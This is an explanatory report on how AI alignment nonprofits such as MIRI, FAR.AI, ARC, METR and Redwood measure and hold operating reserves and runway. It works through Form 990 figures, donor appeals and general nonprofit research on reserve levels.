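# Operating reserves and runway at AI alignment nonprofits

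## What operating reserves and runway are, and how they are measured

AI alignment nonprofits are small research charities that work on keeping advanced AI systems in line with what people want. Salaries are their main cost, and most of their income comes from a few large funders and the rest from individual donors. An operating reserve is the money such a charity keeps back in case its income falls. Runway is how long it could keep operating on the money it already has.

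Apart Research, an AI safety lab, asked the public for $954,800 to fund about a year of work, including $691,200 to pay the equivalent of eight full-time staff, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now puts much of its effort into communications and AI governance, raised $1.8M from roughly 350 donors in its December 2025 fundraiser and received $10M from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz in early 2026, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

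### Which money counts

An organisation's net assets are what it owns minus what it owes. Donors often restrict part of this to a purpose or period, such as one research project in 2027, and a grant on such terms is called a restricted grant. The rest is unrestricted net assets, which newer US documents, such as the Nonprofit Operating Reserves Initiative (2023), call "net assets without donor restrictions".

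Even the unrestricted total usually overstates what a charity can spend, because it includes assets such as office buildings. To find the spendable amount, the Charity Commission for England and Wales tells trustees in *Charity reserves* to subtract the land and buildings the charity uses and any money already set aside for essential future spending.

A board may regard only some of its spendable money as its reserve. In *Maintaining Nonprofit Operating Reserves* (2008), the Nonprofit Operating Reserves Initiative Workgroup, a panel of US accountants, association officers and charity finance staff, used "operating reserve" only for the part that a board maintains or formally designates for emergencies, meaning unbudgeted increases in cost or losses of income. Runway counts all spendable money, whether or not the board has set it aside. *Nonprofit Leader Perceptions of Operating Reserves and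 Their Substitutes* notes that the way academics, consultants and practitioners apply the idea of operating reserves "can differ dramatically", so two charities that each report six months of reserves may be counting different things.

Unlike an operating reserve, an endowment is capital that a charity keeps invested so that it can spend the yield. At a yield of 4% a year, a charity would need a $75M endowment to cover $3M of annual spending indefinitely, while a $3M operating reserve would cover it for one year. *What are reserves* (2025), from the Scottish charity regulator OSCR, excludes endowment funds from its definition of reserves. A board can also create a quasi-endowment by setting aside unrestricted money to act like an endowment. The Workgroup advised boards to turn such funds back into operating reserves when the reserve runs low, so an analyst estimating how long a charity could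 survive should probably count them.

### The formula and its pitfalls

Runway in months is spendable money divided by monthly net spending. Net spending is expenses minus income that is reasonably certain to continue, such as fees the organisation earns. A grant that a funder will probably renew doesn't count as such income, because the calculation is meant to show how long the money would last without the renewal.

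Outsiders can approximate the figure for a US charity from Form 990, the public return it files with the tax authority each year. Philanthropy New York's *Understanding Financial Health Using the IRS Form 990* describes the steps: taking unrestricted net assets, subtracting fixed assets, adding back mortgages, and dividing by a twelfth of the year's total expenses. The amount before dividing is called liquid unrestricted net assets, or LUNA. Mortgages are added back because they have already been deducted from net assets. If a charity owns a $1M building with a $400,000 mortgage, the building adds only $600,000 to its net assets, so subtracting the full $1M would count the loan twice. The City of San Diego's *LUNA Calculation RFQ Tutorial* describes the ratio as the number of months an organisation can operate with no new revenue. This is a slightly harsher test than runway because it ignores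 earned income. The Workgroup's version also excludes depreciation from expenses because depreciation uses no cash.

A hypothetical charity has $6M in total net assets. Of this, $2M is an unspent restricted grant and $1M is a building it owns outright, leaving $3M in unrestricted cash. Its net spending is $3M a year, or $250,000 a month. It plans to hire, and next year's budget is $4.5M.

| Method | Money counted | Monthly spending | Months |
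|---|---|---|---|
| All net assets | $6M | $250,000 | 24 |
| All cash in the bank | $5M | $250,000 | 20 |
| Spendable money | $3M | $250,000 | 12 |
| Spendable money, planned budget | $3M | $375,000 | 8 |

The 24-month and 20-month figures are both wrong, because the charity can't spend the restricted $2M on rent or on a researcher working on something else. The 20-month figure measures cash, which is the easiest number to look up. The Philanthropy New York worksheet lists "months of cash on hand" alongside the LUNA figure.

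A restricted grant extends the charity's runway only if it covers staff the charity already employs. If the restricted grant pays $1M a year of salaries already in the $3M budget, unrestricted money has to cover only $2M a year and lasts 18 months. A grant for a new project brings its own costs with it. The Charity Commission says that restricted funds aren't reserves, but they may reduce the need for reserves in the work they pay for.

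Charities often get their reserves figure wrong. *Charity reserves policies* (2018), by the regulator the Charity Commission, examined a random sample of 106 sets of accounts from charities with incomes above £500,000. In 22% of the accounts, the reserves figure followed the Commission's guidance. Another 33% gave no figure, 30% failed to deduct buildings or earmarked money, and 5% reported cash or net current assets instead. The Commission attributed most of the errors to trustees who think reserves are the same as total unrestricted funds. These are British accounts for periods ending in 2016, so the percentages may not carry over to American research groups, but the mistakes are easy to make anywhere. For a US charity, the best check is the note in its audited accounts on the liquid resources available over the next 12 months, though the accountants' association AICPA & CIMA points out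 that the rules prescribe no format for it.

The date of the balance matters too. Form 990 shows the position on the last day of the financial year, which is close to the annual peak for a charity that raises money from individuals in December and closes its books on the 31st. In MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, $1.29M of the $1.8M from individual donors arrived on or after 25 December. If the invented charity raised its whole income that way, its 12 months of runway on New Year's Eve would fall to almost nothing by the following Christmas. This is why the Workgroup's recommended minimum of three months applies to the lowest point of the year. A charity whose money all comes in at the end of December would need 15 months of reserves at the year's end to meet it.

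Runway also depends on which spending figure the reserves are divided by. In the table, using the planned budget instead of last year's spending cuts the charity's runway from 12 months to eight. The eight-month figure is pessimistic because it assumes every new hire starts on the first day. If hiring takes all year and spending rises evenly from $250,000 a month to $375,000, the $3M lasts just under ten months.

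Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) shows how runway depends on the budget used to calculate it. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, had two budgets for 2026, a baseline of $4.1M and an expansion budget of $5.1M. It reported having funding until mid-December 2026 on the baseline. If it spent evenly through the year, the same money would run out in early October on the expansion budget. To reach June 2027, it requested $2.4M on the baseline and $3.9M on the expansion budget.

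MIRI has calculated its runway using planned spending. MIRI (2024) expected to end that year with $16M, which would have lasted about 34 months at its 2024 spending of $5.6M. Based on its staffing and hiring plans, it estimated a runway of just over two years.

A runway figure is hard to use without a stated divisor, because the right divisor depends on the purpose. Dividing reserves by current spending shows how long the present team can last, which is the relevant number for a charity in trouble because it can cancel hires it hasn't made. Once new hires have signed contracts, the larger planned budget is the right divisor. Planned budgets tend to overestimate spending when hiring is slow, though. MIRI had expected to fall below two years of reserves by late 2024 and didn't, partly because it spent less than it had forecast.

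### Three to six months

Charities are usually advised to hold three to six months of expenses in reserve. Propel Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Operating Reserves and Policy Examples* (2024) describes this as a commonly used goal, with a maximum of two years' budget and a minimum of one full payroll, including taxes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Often Live on the Fiscal Brink* (2023) attributes the figure of "at least three to six months" to financial experts.

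*The Key to Long Term Financial Health* (New York Nonprofit Press, 2012) traces the lower figure to banks, which generally recommend three months of LUNA. The Workgroup arrived at the same figure in 2008, expressed as 25% of the annual expense budget, through consensus among its members rather than statistical analysis, and offered it as a starting point. The white paper states that its documents are not research papers, and it quotes one member, the accountant Richard Larkin, as saying that no agreed industry benchmark exists. The figure spread anyway. The Kendeda Fund, an American foundation that was about to close, designed a $7.6M programme around it, in which grantees raised 12.5% of their annual budget and Kendeda matched the sum to bring them to three months. Neither Propel nor the Chronicle explains how the upper figure of six months was derived.

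People who work with the three-month rule don't treat it as binding. Kate Barr, a former head of Propel, recalls in *How I Learned to Love Cash Reserves* that she used to call it part truth and part myth, and suggested as little as one or two months for some charities, depending on how steady their income was. The 2009 downturn made her take some of that back, but she still holds that each charity has to set its own target. The Charity Commission says that no level, "or even a range", is right for all charities. Georgetown University's *Using Operating Reserves During a Crisis* gives six to 12 months as the goal of stronger nonprofits. Irvin and Furneaux (2021) use data on revenue fluctuations in *Surviving the Black Swan Event* to argue that three months may be far too little for some organisations. MIRI (2025) aims for at least two years.

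### Why a research team with few funders may need a different figure

The reserves a nonprofit needs depend partly on how its income arrives. A charity with thousands of small donors loses money gradually in a bad year, while a lab with three funders can lose a third of its budget at once if one grant isn't renewed. The Workgroup listed dependence on one donor for 10% or more of the annual budget among the reasons to hold more than the minimum, and alignment nonprofits can be far above that threshold. Moskovitz's $10M was more than MIRI's median projection of $8M for its entire 2026 budget.

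Suppose the invented charity followed the three-month rule and held $750,000, and one funder paid 60% of its $3M budget. If that grant were not renewed, the charity would fall short by $150,000 a month. Its reserves would cover the shortfall for five months, during which it would have to replace $1.8M a year in funding or shrink to less than half its size.

Hiring is slow as well. Forethought advertised research posts in October 2025 and was still assessing candidates when it published its appeal, and the number of offers depended partly on what it raised. A charity with three months of money can't honestly promise a researcher a two-year project. MIRI said the new donations, which roughly tripled its reserves, would let it be "much more confident" about hiring. Kendeda quotes an executive director who took her job partly because the organisation had a reserve. One quotation chosen by the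 funder that helped pay for the reserve isn't much evidence, but it is plausible that reserves help with recruiting.

The remaining reason is that a research charity has little to cut except people. If Apart had raised its full $954,800 and then eliminated its $156,000 in programme costs, 12 months of funding would have lasted a little over 14 months. Any further savings would have required layoffs. According to the Workgroup, when charities run out of reserves, staff go without part of their pay, and some leave for more stable jobs. In a team of eight or 15, a few departures can end a line of research, and money that arrives six months later has to pay for recruiting and training replacements. How long rebuilding takes is uncertain, and it surely differs between a group with one irreplaceable lead and a group whose members can all do each other's work.

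Larkin's list for the Workgroup also includes factors that justify a smaller reserve, such as backup funders who would help in an emergency and a board that wants every available dollar spent on current work. The Charity Commission warns that excessive reserves limit what a charity does for its beneficiaries. An alignment nonprofit whose main funder is reliably supportive and decides quickly could reasonably hold less than one that waits months for a funding decision.

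The standard advice also doesn't match the risk these organisations run. Propel says that operating reserves should solve temporary problems and should not cover a permanent loss of income, and Georgetown says much the same. But a charity with three funders has most to fear from losing one of them permanently. A reserve can't replace that funder, but it can cover expenses while the charity looks for another or, failing that, shuts down in an orderly way, which Propel accepts as a worst-case use. On that view, the reserve should cover the time needed to get a replacement grant plus the time needed for an orderly closure. For a small research group, there's no particular reason for that total to be three months or six.

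## What alignment nonprofits aim to hold and what their accounts show

Few alignment nonprofits publish a reserve target, and the two clearest targets are well above the usual three to six months of expenses. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that tries to prevent worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, aims for 12 months, and MIRI aims for at least two years. Most other groups that ask the public for money give the date their money will run out or the period they want to cover, so outsiders have to estimate their reserves from their tax returns.

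### Stated targets

The table below covers appeals from 2025 and 2026. CLR, Forethought and Apart do research. The AI Policy Institute polls Americans about AI, and Mox runs a community space in San Francisco for people working on AI safety. Those two don't do alignment research, but they probably appeal to many of the same donors.

| Organisation | Target or request | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
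| Center on Long-Term Risk | 12 months of reserves; $400,000 sought | Plans for 2026 | Expanding while keeping the reserve at its target |
| Forethought | Money until June 2027, up from mid-December 2026 | Late 2025 | Hiring more researchers, including senior ones |
| Apart | About a year of funding ($954,800) | 2025 | Mainly paying the equivalent of eight full-time staff |
| Mox | Six months of expected costs plus a cash reserve | Early 2026 | Committing to future operations, with a buffer for surprises |
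| AI Policy Institute | The rest of a $3.87M budget, with about $1.8M in hand | 2026 | Avoiding cuts to polling and to its work with Congress |

Only CLR gives a reserve target in the strict sense. The others name a period they want to fund, which leaves them with less in reserve. If CLR meets its target at the end of 2026, it can work through all of 2027 with no new income, whereas Forethought will have about six months of money left on that date if it raises its full request. Forethought budgeted those six months at the spending rate it expects at the end of 2026, which is the right rate if it is hiring during the year.

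A reserve target stated in months also grows with the payroll. Suppose a new researcher costs CLR $120,000 a year (an invented figure). CLR would need $240,000 in the first year, half to pay the researcher and half to keep its reserve at 12 months of the larger budget. CLR planned to add one to three empirical researchers, another researcher to work on when and how to intervene, and a community coordinator. On these assumptions, even three of those hires for a full year would require $720,000, well over the $400,000 it asked for. CLR may have had other money for some of them, since it already had grants from two other funders for part of its research, or it may have expected them to start late in the year.

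CLR doesn't explain why it chose 12 months. A year would cover one full round of annual grants and donations, a sensible minimum for a group that raises most of its money once a year. One reason MIRI gives for its two years is the freedom to start long-term projects.

Mox had only a few months of runway when it made its appeal, and its position depends heavily on whether its customers stay. Memberships, offices and outside fellowships bring in about $100,000 a month, and its costs are about $130,000, so it needs only $30,000 a month from donors. The $200,000 it wanted for continuing operations with a buffer would last between six and seven months if that revenue held up, but only about a month and a half if it stopped. Most research groups have so little earned income that this risk hardly arises.

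The AI Policy Institute's runway depends heavily on whether it is calculated from current or planned spending. Its charitable arm spent $1.12M in 2025 and held about $1.8M, which would last 19 months at its 2025 rate of spending but less than six months at its base budget for 2026.

The pseudonymous writer Larks estimated reserves across the field in a yearly post, *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, from 2016 to 2021. Larks divided each organisation's cash and grants by its next year's budget. By that method the AI Policy Institute has 5.6 months of reserves. The method suits donors who want to know how urgently a group needs money this year, but it understates the runway of a group whose budget includes plans it may not carry out. Larks regarded the estimates as only suggestive, and in later posts gave less weight to appeals from groups that wanted much more than about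 18 months of reserves. The series is probably the closest thing the field has to a historical record of runway, but it covers only the calmer years before the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and took a large funder of AI safety work with it.

Written reserve policies are rarer than targets. One *Reserves & investments policy*, which doesn't name its nonprofit, divides unrestricted money by how quickly the organisation may need it. It calls for one to three months of spending in a bank account and another six to 12 months in an interest-bearing account for emergencies such as a legal dispute or an unexpected loss of funding. Anything beyond that total of seven to 15 months goes into stocks and bonds. The policy counts these months using the "unrestricted spend rate", which covers only costs paid from unrestricted money, and handles restricted grants separately. Dividing reserves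 by this rate gives a better measure of runway than dividing them by total expenses, but outsiders can rarely calculate it because a US tax return doesn't split spending that way.

Published targets come from a skewed sample, because organisations mostly announce them when they are asking for money. A group in trouble has more reason to do that than one with three years of funding. Apart, which ran its public campaign with a short runway, said that other AI safety organisations are similarly dependent on a few funders. Fundraisers also have some incentive to set a high target, since they can ask for the difference between the target and their bank balance. This doesn't mean CLR's 12-month target is insincere, but five appeals can't establish what is normal in the field.

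### Estimating runway from a tax return

Tax returns also cover groups that never make a public appeal. According to *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings, tax-exempt US organisations have to file a full Form 990 once they reach $200,000 in revenue or $500,000 in assets. Most alignment research groups with staff meet that threshold.

FAR.AI, a California nonprofit founded in 2022, has most of the complications in its accounts. It does technical AI safety research, runs a coworking space in Berkeley with 40 to 50 members, and makes grants to other researchers. It posts its tax returns on a page titled *We are committed to transparency*, and Siviq, a website that republishes tax data, breaks down the return for 2024.

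| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total net assets, 31 December 2024 | $22,459,867 |
| Subtract net assets with donor restrictions | $14,797,659 |
| Unrestricted net assets | $7,662,208 |
| Subtract land, buildings and equipment | $111,178 |
| Spendable money | $7,551,030 |
| Total expenses in 2024 | $8,602,996 |
| Expenses per month | $716,916 |
| Runway | 10.5 months |

Removing restricted money changes the runway estimate most, because that money is two-thirds of FAR.AI's net assets. Dividing all net assets by monthly expenses would give 31 months, and dividing the $19.4M in savings would give 27. Subtracting property changes almost nothing, since FAR.AI owns no buildings and its equipment is worth about five days of spending.

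Smaller choices about what to count change the runway estimate by a few months in either direction. FAR.AI's assets include about $426,000 of prepaid costs, intangible assets and unspecified "other assets", which it may not be able to turn into cash. Without them, the runway is 9.9 months. Its expenses include $1.46M in grants to other researchers. If FAR.AI stopped making those grants in a crisis, its money would last 12.7 months, or 13.5 months if it also kept its $429,091 of earned revenue. Whether to count the grants depends on who funded them. If a funder gave FAR.AI restricted money to pass on, the grants did not draw on its unrestricted reserve.

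FAR.AI's earned revenue is unlikely ever to be a large part of this calculation. In 2024 it was less than 2% of total revenue, and FAR.AI limits what it takes from for-profit AI developers to 10% to protect its independence. A lab that studies the risks of AI companies' products has good reasons to refuse their money, but doing so means it needs a larger reserve.

Growth affected FAR.AI's runway more than any of these choices. At the end of 2023 it had $5.27M in spendable money and had spent $2.8M over the year, which gives a runway of 22.6 months. In 2024 it added $2.3M to its unrestricted net assets, but its spending tripled, so its runway fell by more than half. The 22.6-month figure was already misleading at the end of 2023, because the same money would have lasted a little over seven months at FAR.AI's 2024 rate of spending.

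Most of the restricted $14.8M in FAR.AI's 2024 return may well come from one grant. *Grantable's Far Ai Inc*, a page compiled from funders' own filings, lists a single grant of $14,420,253 from National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that manages giving accounts for individual donors. Grantable dates the grant to 2025, but a funder whose financial year ends in mid-2025 would list a late-2024 grant under that year. If the grant is part of the restricted money, one donor provided about 62% of FAR.AI's contributions in 2024.

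Under US accounting rules, a charity records an unconditional grant as income when the funder promises it, even if the money is meant to last several years. FAR.AI therefore reported a surplus of $15.7M in a year when it spent $8.6M. As it spends that money, its later returns could show large deficits even if everything goes to plan. Any one of these returns would be badly misleading on its own.

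If the restricted money pays for researchers FAR.AI already employs, its runway is much closer to 31 months than to 10.5. Audited accounts normally describe donors' restrictions in a note, so a funder considering a large grant should ask for the accounts.

### Four organisations compared

The next table applies the same method to four organisations whose financial years end on 31 December. For FAR.AI and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on aligning machine learning systems, it uses unrestricted net assets less property, from Siviq. For Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and METR, which tests what AI systems can do without human help, it uses total net assets from ProPublica's summaries. Those summaries don't separate restricted money, so the figures for Redwood and METR are upper limits. The last column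 divides the same assets by the organisation's spending in the following year.

| Organisation | Year | Money counted | Expenses | Months at that year's spending | Months at next year's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 2023 | $5.27M | $2.80M | 22.6 | 7.4 |
| FAR.AI | 2024 | $7.55M | $8.60M | 10.5 | – |
| ARC | 2023 | $5.89M | $6.27M | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| ARC | 2024 | $3.30M | $9.05M | 4.4 | – |
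| METR | 2024 | $5.40M (total) | $8.23M | 7.9 | – |
| Redwood | 2021 | $11.56M (total) | $2.34M | 59.3 | 10.9 |
| Redwood | 2022 | $10.85M (total) | $12.76M | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Redwood | 2023 | $8.30M (total) | $12.59M | 7.9 | 34.1 |
| Redwood | 2024 | $6.50M (total) | $2.92M | 26.7 | – |

Most of the 2024 figures are above the three to six months usually recommended to charities, and only Redwood's is clearly above CLR's 12. But the figures are unstable. The following year's spending is known in five cases, and the past year's spending gave roughly the right answer in only one of them, Redwood in 2022. FAR.AI, ARC and Redwood in 2021 all went on to spend much faster than the calculation assumed, and Redwood in 2023 went on to spend much more slowly. These young organisations can triple in size or shrink by three-quarters within a year, so a runway calculated from a tax return is a rough guess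 unless the organisation's current budget is also available.

ARC's 4.4 months is the most misleading number in the table. In 2024 ARC's evaluations team became METR, a separate charity, and ARC gave it $4,477,169 in starting funds. Form 990 counts that payment as an ordinary expense, so it makes up almost half of ARC's spending for the year. Leaving it out of spending gives 8.7 months.

Even 8.7 months is too low, because ARC also paid for the evaluations team until the separation was complete in May. According to the return, the theory programme, which stayed with ARC, cost $1.88M. Adding all of ARC's management and fundraising costs brings the total to $2.41M, and at that rate the $3.3M would last 16.4 months. This may be slightly too high, since ARC hired three full-time researchers during the year and a full year of their salaries would only appear in 2025. About $490,000 of its assets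 are also of an unspecified kind and may not be easy to spend. Still, roughly 12 to 16 months is a much better estimate of ARC's runway at the end of 2024 than 4.4.

METR's 7.9 months, by contrast, is probably too high. *ProPublica's Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists what each senior employee earned from METR and from related organisations. Four technical and policy staff, including METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes, received about 30% to 33% of their 2024 pay from a related organisation, almost certainly ARC. This suggests that METR's $8.23M of expenses covers only about eight months of normal spending. If so, METR was spending roughly $1M a month, and its $5.4M would have lasted a little over five months.

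Almost all of that money came from ARC. METR reported $13.6M in revenue for 2024, but without the starting grant it would have finished its first year with about $930,000, less than a month of spending. The separation also split one reserve between two organisations. Before it, ARC's total net assets covered 13.7 months of its 2023 expenses. The evaluations work grew quickly without a matching increase in the reserve, and at the end of 2024 the two charities together had $8.7M, about eight months of their combined spending excluding the grant between them.

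Redwood's returns cover the longest period. It raised $13.9M in 2021 and spent $2.3M, which gave it nearly five years of runway by the usual calculation. In 2022 it spent $12.8M, and it ran a deficit every year from 2022 through 2024. Its 2023 return lists four members of technical staff who left during the year. In 2024 its expenses fell by 77%, to $2.9M.

In 2024 Redwood received $9,659 in contributions. Its total revenue was $22,060, enough for less than three days of work, so it lived almost entirely on savings. The return doesn't show whether funders turned Redwood down or whether it didn't ask because it had enough. If Redwood had entered 2024 with only three months of its 2023 spending, about $3.1M, it would have ended the year with around $250,000, even after shrinking so much. It actually finished with $6.5M. That figure includes an adjustment of about $1.1M, because Redwood's net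 assets fell by only $1.8M although its expenses exceeded its revenue by $2.9M. ProPublica's summary doesn't break down the difference.

Redwood's case also shows that a long runway isn't always a sign of caution. Its runway rose from 7.9 months to 26.7 in a year when it raised almost nothing, only because it became a much smaller organisation. A donor who compared it with ARC or METR on runway alone might wrongly conclude that Redwood had been saving while the others were reckless.

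### What the returns leave out

The returns are old by the time the public can read them. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, records that the tax authority received ARC's returns for 2022 and 2023 on 15 November of the following year, ten and a half months after each financial year ended. In August 2026 the latest return on ProPublica's METR page was for 2024. Anyone checking in October 2026 is probably seeing balances from 21 months earlier. Every organisation in the table except Redwood has had time since then to spend all the money the table counts, so any that is still operating at a similar size has raised more. A 2024 return is therefore good evidence of how an organisation handled its money, but not of whether it needs a donation today.

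The figures are also less reliable than audited accounts. *Form 990 Data Quality and Reliability* (2026), a research note in a journal on the nonprofit sector, notes that the data are unaudited and follow tax rules, which differ from normal accounting standards. This makes little difference for the two organisations where a comparison is possible. FAR.AI's expenses on its return match its audited statements to the dollar. ARC's audited expenses were $455,279 higher than on its return, about 5%. Such differences often come from donated services, which a charity must record in its accounts but doesn't pay for. Including the difference would reduce ARC's runway by about a week. Copying errors also seem rare. *Longterm Wiki's Far Ai Inc*, a stored copy of ProPublica's page, has the same totals for FAR.AI as Siviq, although it dates the charity's tax exemption to November 2020, almost two years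 before FAR.AI incorporated.

Promised grants make a charity's reserves harder to judge. A charity counts an unconditional promise as an asset before the cash arrives, but a conditional one, such as a second-year payment that depends on progress in the first, stays out of the accounts until the condition is met. Reported assets can therefore include money the charity doesn't yet have and omit money it is likely to receive. FAR.AI had $3.1M in accounts receivable at the end of 2024, some of which may be promised grants. On the most pessimistic reading of its accounts, in which all its restricted money was already in the bank, it had only $4.6M in cash for everything else. That would cover 6.4 months of spending, compared with a runway of 10.5 months on paper, and a lab in that position might have trouble paying staff while it waited for a late grant.

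*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI's own announcement, gives a larger total than any figure in its 2024 return, which reports $23.3M in contributions. At least $6.7M of the announced sum must therefore belong to other years or be money FAR.AI hadn't yet recorded. Press releases tend to add up commitments over several years, while returns divide them by accounting rules, so the two needn't agree. A donor would need the payment schedule to work out FAR.AI's runway, and neither document includes it.

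Some organisations have no return of their own because they are projects inside an existing charity, which receives their grants and pays their staff. New groups often start under this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship. FAR.AI spent most of 2022 as a project of Players Philanthropy Fund, and its finances for those months are part of that charity's accounts. FAR.AI now appears to sponsor other projects itself, since its 2024 return lists a "Fiscally Sponsored Project Director" among its best-paid staff. Some of its restricted money and some of its $8.6M in expenses may therefore belong to those projects. To estimate the runway for FAR.AI's own researchers, a funder would have to subtract these amounts before dividing reserves by expenses.

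## What studies of nonprofits in general find about reserves

Researchers have compared reserves across thousands of US nonprofits, many of them hospitals, universities, arts groups and social service charities. Charities with larger reserves cut spending less when their income falls, although the benefit looks modest. Those that hold far more than similar charities also spend a little more on overheads and executive pay. Researchers haven't proven that reserves help a charity survive, because a charity that has run surpluses for years has both a bigger reserve and better prospects.

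### Which charities hold reserves

Calabrese found in *Running on Empty* that "significant numbers" of US nonprofits had no operating reserve. A conference poster, *Do Nonprofit Organizations Need a Rainy-Day Fund?*, reports that nearly 30% had no reserve and 60% had less than three months of expenses, though those figures may cover only charities around Washington, DC.

Size was not an important predictor in Calabrese's data, so the shortage isn't limited to small charities. Reserves were lower at charities that could borrow or had an endowment, which makes sense because either can substitute for a reserve. They were also lower where public funding was concentrated, even though dependence on one source is normally a reason to save more. Government funders may leave charities little surplus to save, or charities may trust them to keep paying. Calabrese suggests that nonprofits undervalue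 reserves because they are judged on what they spend.

*Financial factors that influence the size of nonprofit operating reserves* (2015) used 460,437 observations from 1998 to 2003. Reserves were larger at charities with higher profit margins and at those that spent a larger share of their money on administration. The link with margins is partly arithmetic, because a reserve is mostly the sum of past surpluses. Because of this link, charities with reserves also tend to be more profitable than those without, so comparing the two groups makes reserves look more useful than they are.

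Charities that expect trouble save more, so comparing charities with large and small reserves could make reserves look useless even when they help. Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, analysed 41,752 annual tax returns from 8,727 organisations between 1992 and 2001. Holdings were larger at charities with volatile revenue and smaller at large charities and those with access to debt. These factors, together with differences between states and industries, explained only about 24% of the variation in holdings.

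A clean test of the effects of reserves would need to compare similar charities whose reserves differ for an outside reason, such as a funder awarding reserve grants by lottery. The studies below use weaker methods.

### Whether reserves protect spending

In *Do operating reserves stabilize spending by nonprofit organizations?* (2018), Calabrese later used tax returns from 1995 to 2011 to test whether reserves kept each charity's spending close to its trend. Reserves only slightly narrowed the gap when spending fell below trend. When spending was above trend, charities didn't save enough to bring it back into line, which he took as a sign that managers value current spending over saving. Reserves protected programmes and overheads about equally.

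His main method, a fixed-effects regression, compares each charity with itself over time, so consistently good management at some charities can't explain the result. He then used a Heckman model to correct for the fact that the charities below trend at a given time aren't a random group. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between charities, but it can't rule out other changes within a charity, such as a new director who both improves fundraising and builds up savings.

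The small effect may also be partly due to poor measurement. *Nonprofit Leader Perceptions of Operating Reserves and Their Substitutes* describes leaders who see other resources as substitutes for a strictly defined reserve. If a charity with no reserve on its tax return has something else to fall back on, comparing it with a charity that has a reserve will understate the effect of reserves.

Calabrese concluded that six months of reserves, the upper end of the usual advice, is too little to keep all spending on trend through a bad period, though it may be enough to limit the drop while managers look for alternatives. If the hypothetical charity from earlier lost the funder that provides 60% of its budget, six months of reserves would cover its full spending for ten months.

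COVID-19 was a clearer test of reserves because it hit almost every charity within weeks. *Are you ready* (Kim and Mason, 2020) reports a survey of more than 600 human service and arts nonprofits, conducted while most states had stay-at-home restrictions. Those with larger reserves were less likely to reduce their hours, lose staff or have trouble getting supplies and outside services. *COVID-19 and Nonprofits* (NORPanel, 2020) summarises what appears to be the same survey, with 614 responses between 20 April and 8 May 2020. NORPanel is a panel of nonprofit leaders run at Georgia State University.

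| | Human services | Arts and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 403 | 211 |
| Average reserve, in months of expenses | 5.75 | 6.1 |
| Average estimate of how long they could continue | 9.31 months | 8.99 months |
| Expected revenue over six months, best case | −19.3% | −29.5% |
| Expected revenue over six months, worst case | −37.3% | −48.5% |
| Had already furloughed or laid off staff | 30% | 33% |

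The leaders expected their organizations to last about three months longer than reserves alone would cover, presumably because they expected to lose only part of their income. Both averages are somewhat low because the form recorded anything over 12 months as 13. They may also be unrepresentative, since they come from leaders who volunteered for a research panel and reported their own figures.

Weighting the answers to match national tax data changed some results a great deal. The share of human service organisations reporting a shortage of services from vendors or partners fell from 24% to 4%, while the share reporting layoffs and furloughs fell only from 30% to 26%. The staffing result matters most to a research group, which has few vendors and no opening hours.

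Kim and Mason measured reserves and cuts at about the same time, so their survey can't separate the effect of a reserve from the effect of whatever allowed a charity to build one. It also covers the first two months of the crisis, when few charities would have had time to close. Any follow-up on survival would have to account for government aid, because a charity that survived with aid might have failed without it, whatever its reserve. In *Pandemic aid helped nonprofits, but many are still struggling*, Mason and Kim describe a relief package that included $470 million for arts and cultural organisations.

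Evidence from companies points the same way. *The Black Swan problem* used 65 years of accounts from Compustat, a database of company finances, to study unexpected falls in revenue of 30% to 90% in one year. Cash was the deciding factor in how badly these falls affected employment, while neither equity capital nor flexible operations protected it reliably. A small research group loses a similar share of its revenue when its main funder leaves. Cash probably matters at least as much to a charity, which has no shares to sell.

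### Reserve targets from past changes in income

Irvin and Furneaux measured how much revenue had varied in 25 nonprofit subsectors and used this to calculate how large a reserve each would need. The targets differed widely, and the highest was one year of total expenses. CLR's 12 months equals that highest target, and MIRI's two years is twice as high.

These targets show how much money would absorb a subsector's usual swings in revenue, but not whether charities with that much money survived more often. They also don't reflect differences among charities in the same subsector, such as how many funders each one has.

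Duncan Mayer, then a doctoral candidate, applied survival models to 2,126,894 observations of US public charities from 2010 to 2018. According to The Daily's *Doctoral candidate Duncan Mayer writes about revenue volatility* (2022), a 10% increase in revenue volatility predicted a 7% to 14% increase in the risk of dissolution. If a charity had a 2% chance of closing in a given year (an invented figure), 10% more volatility would raise that to between 2.14% and 2.28%. The study tested volatility, not reserves, so it doesn't show that savings reduce the risk.

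Volatility is also a crude measure of danger, because it usually counts growth as well as decline. Core and colleagues measured it by dividing the standard deviation of five years' revenue by the average, so a charity whose income grows from $1M to $6M is exactly as volatile as one whose income falls from $6M to $1M by the same steps. Denison, Yan and Butler (2019), in *Managing Risk and Growth of Nonprofit Revenue*, argue that a nonprofit may rationally choose volatile income if it also brings growth.

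### The cost of holding too much

Economists worry that managers with a lot of spare money will use it for their own benefit, which they call an agency problem. The risk may be worse in a charity, because it has no shareholders to demand the money back and donors can't easily recover it. To test this, Core and colleagues estimated how much each organisation would normally hold given its size, industry, state, revenue volatility and access to debt, and called anything above that its excess endowment. Their "endowment" includes all cash, savings and securities, so it covers what other writers call a reserve. The median health organisation held about three months of expenses, and the median arts organisation held 16 months.

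Excesses tended to last. Of the organisations that entered the top quarter for excess holdings, 62% were still there five years later, compared with 39% of companies in an earlier study of corporate cash. Those that stayed didn't expand their programmes much faster than other charities, so it's unlikely that most of them were saving for a planned expansion.

Organisations in the top quarter also spent 1.77 percentage points less of their budgets on programmes (the average was about 81%) and paid their chief executives about 8% more. For a charity with a $3M budget, 1.77 points is about $53,000 a year, less than half the $120,000 assumed earlier for one researcher. If its director would otherwise earn $150,000, 8% more is $12,000. Both costs are small compared with losing a research team.

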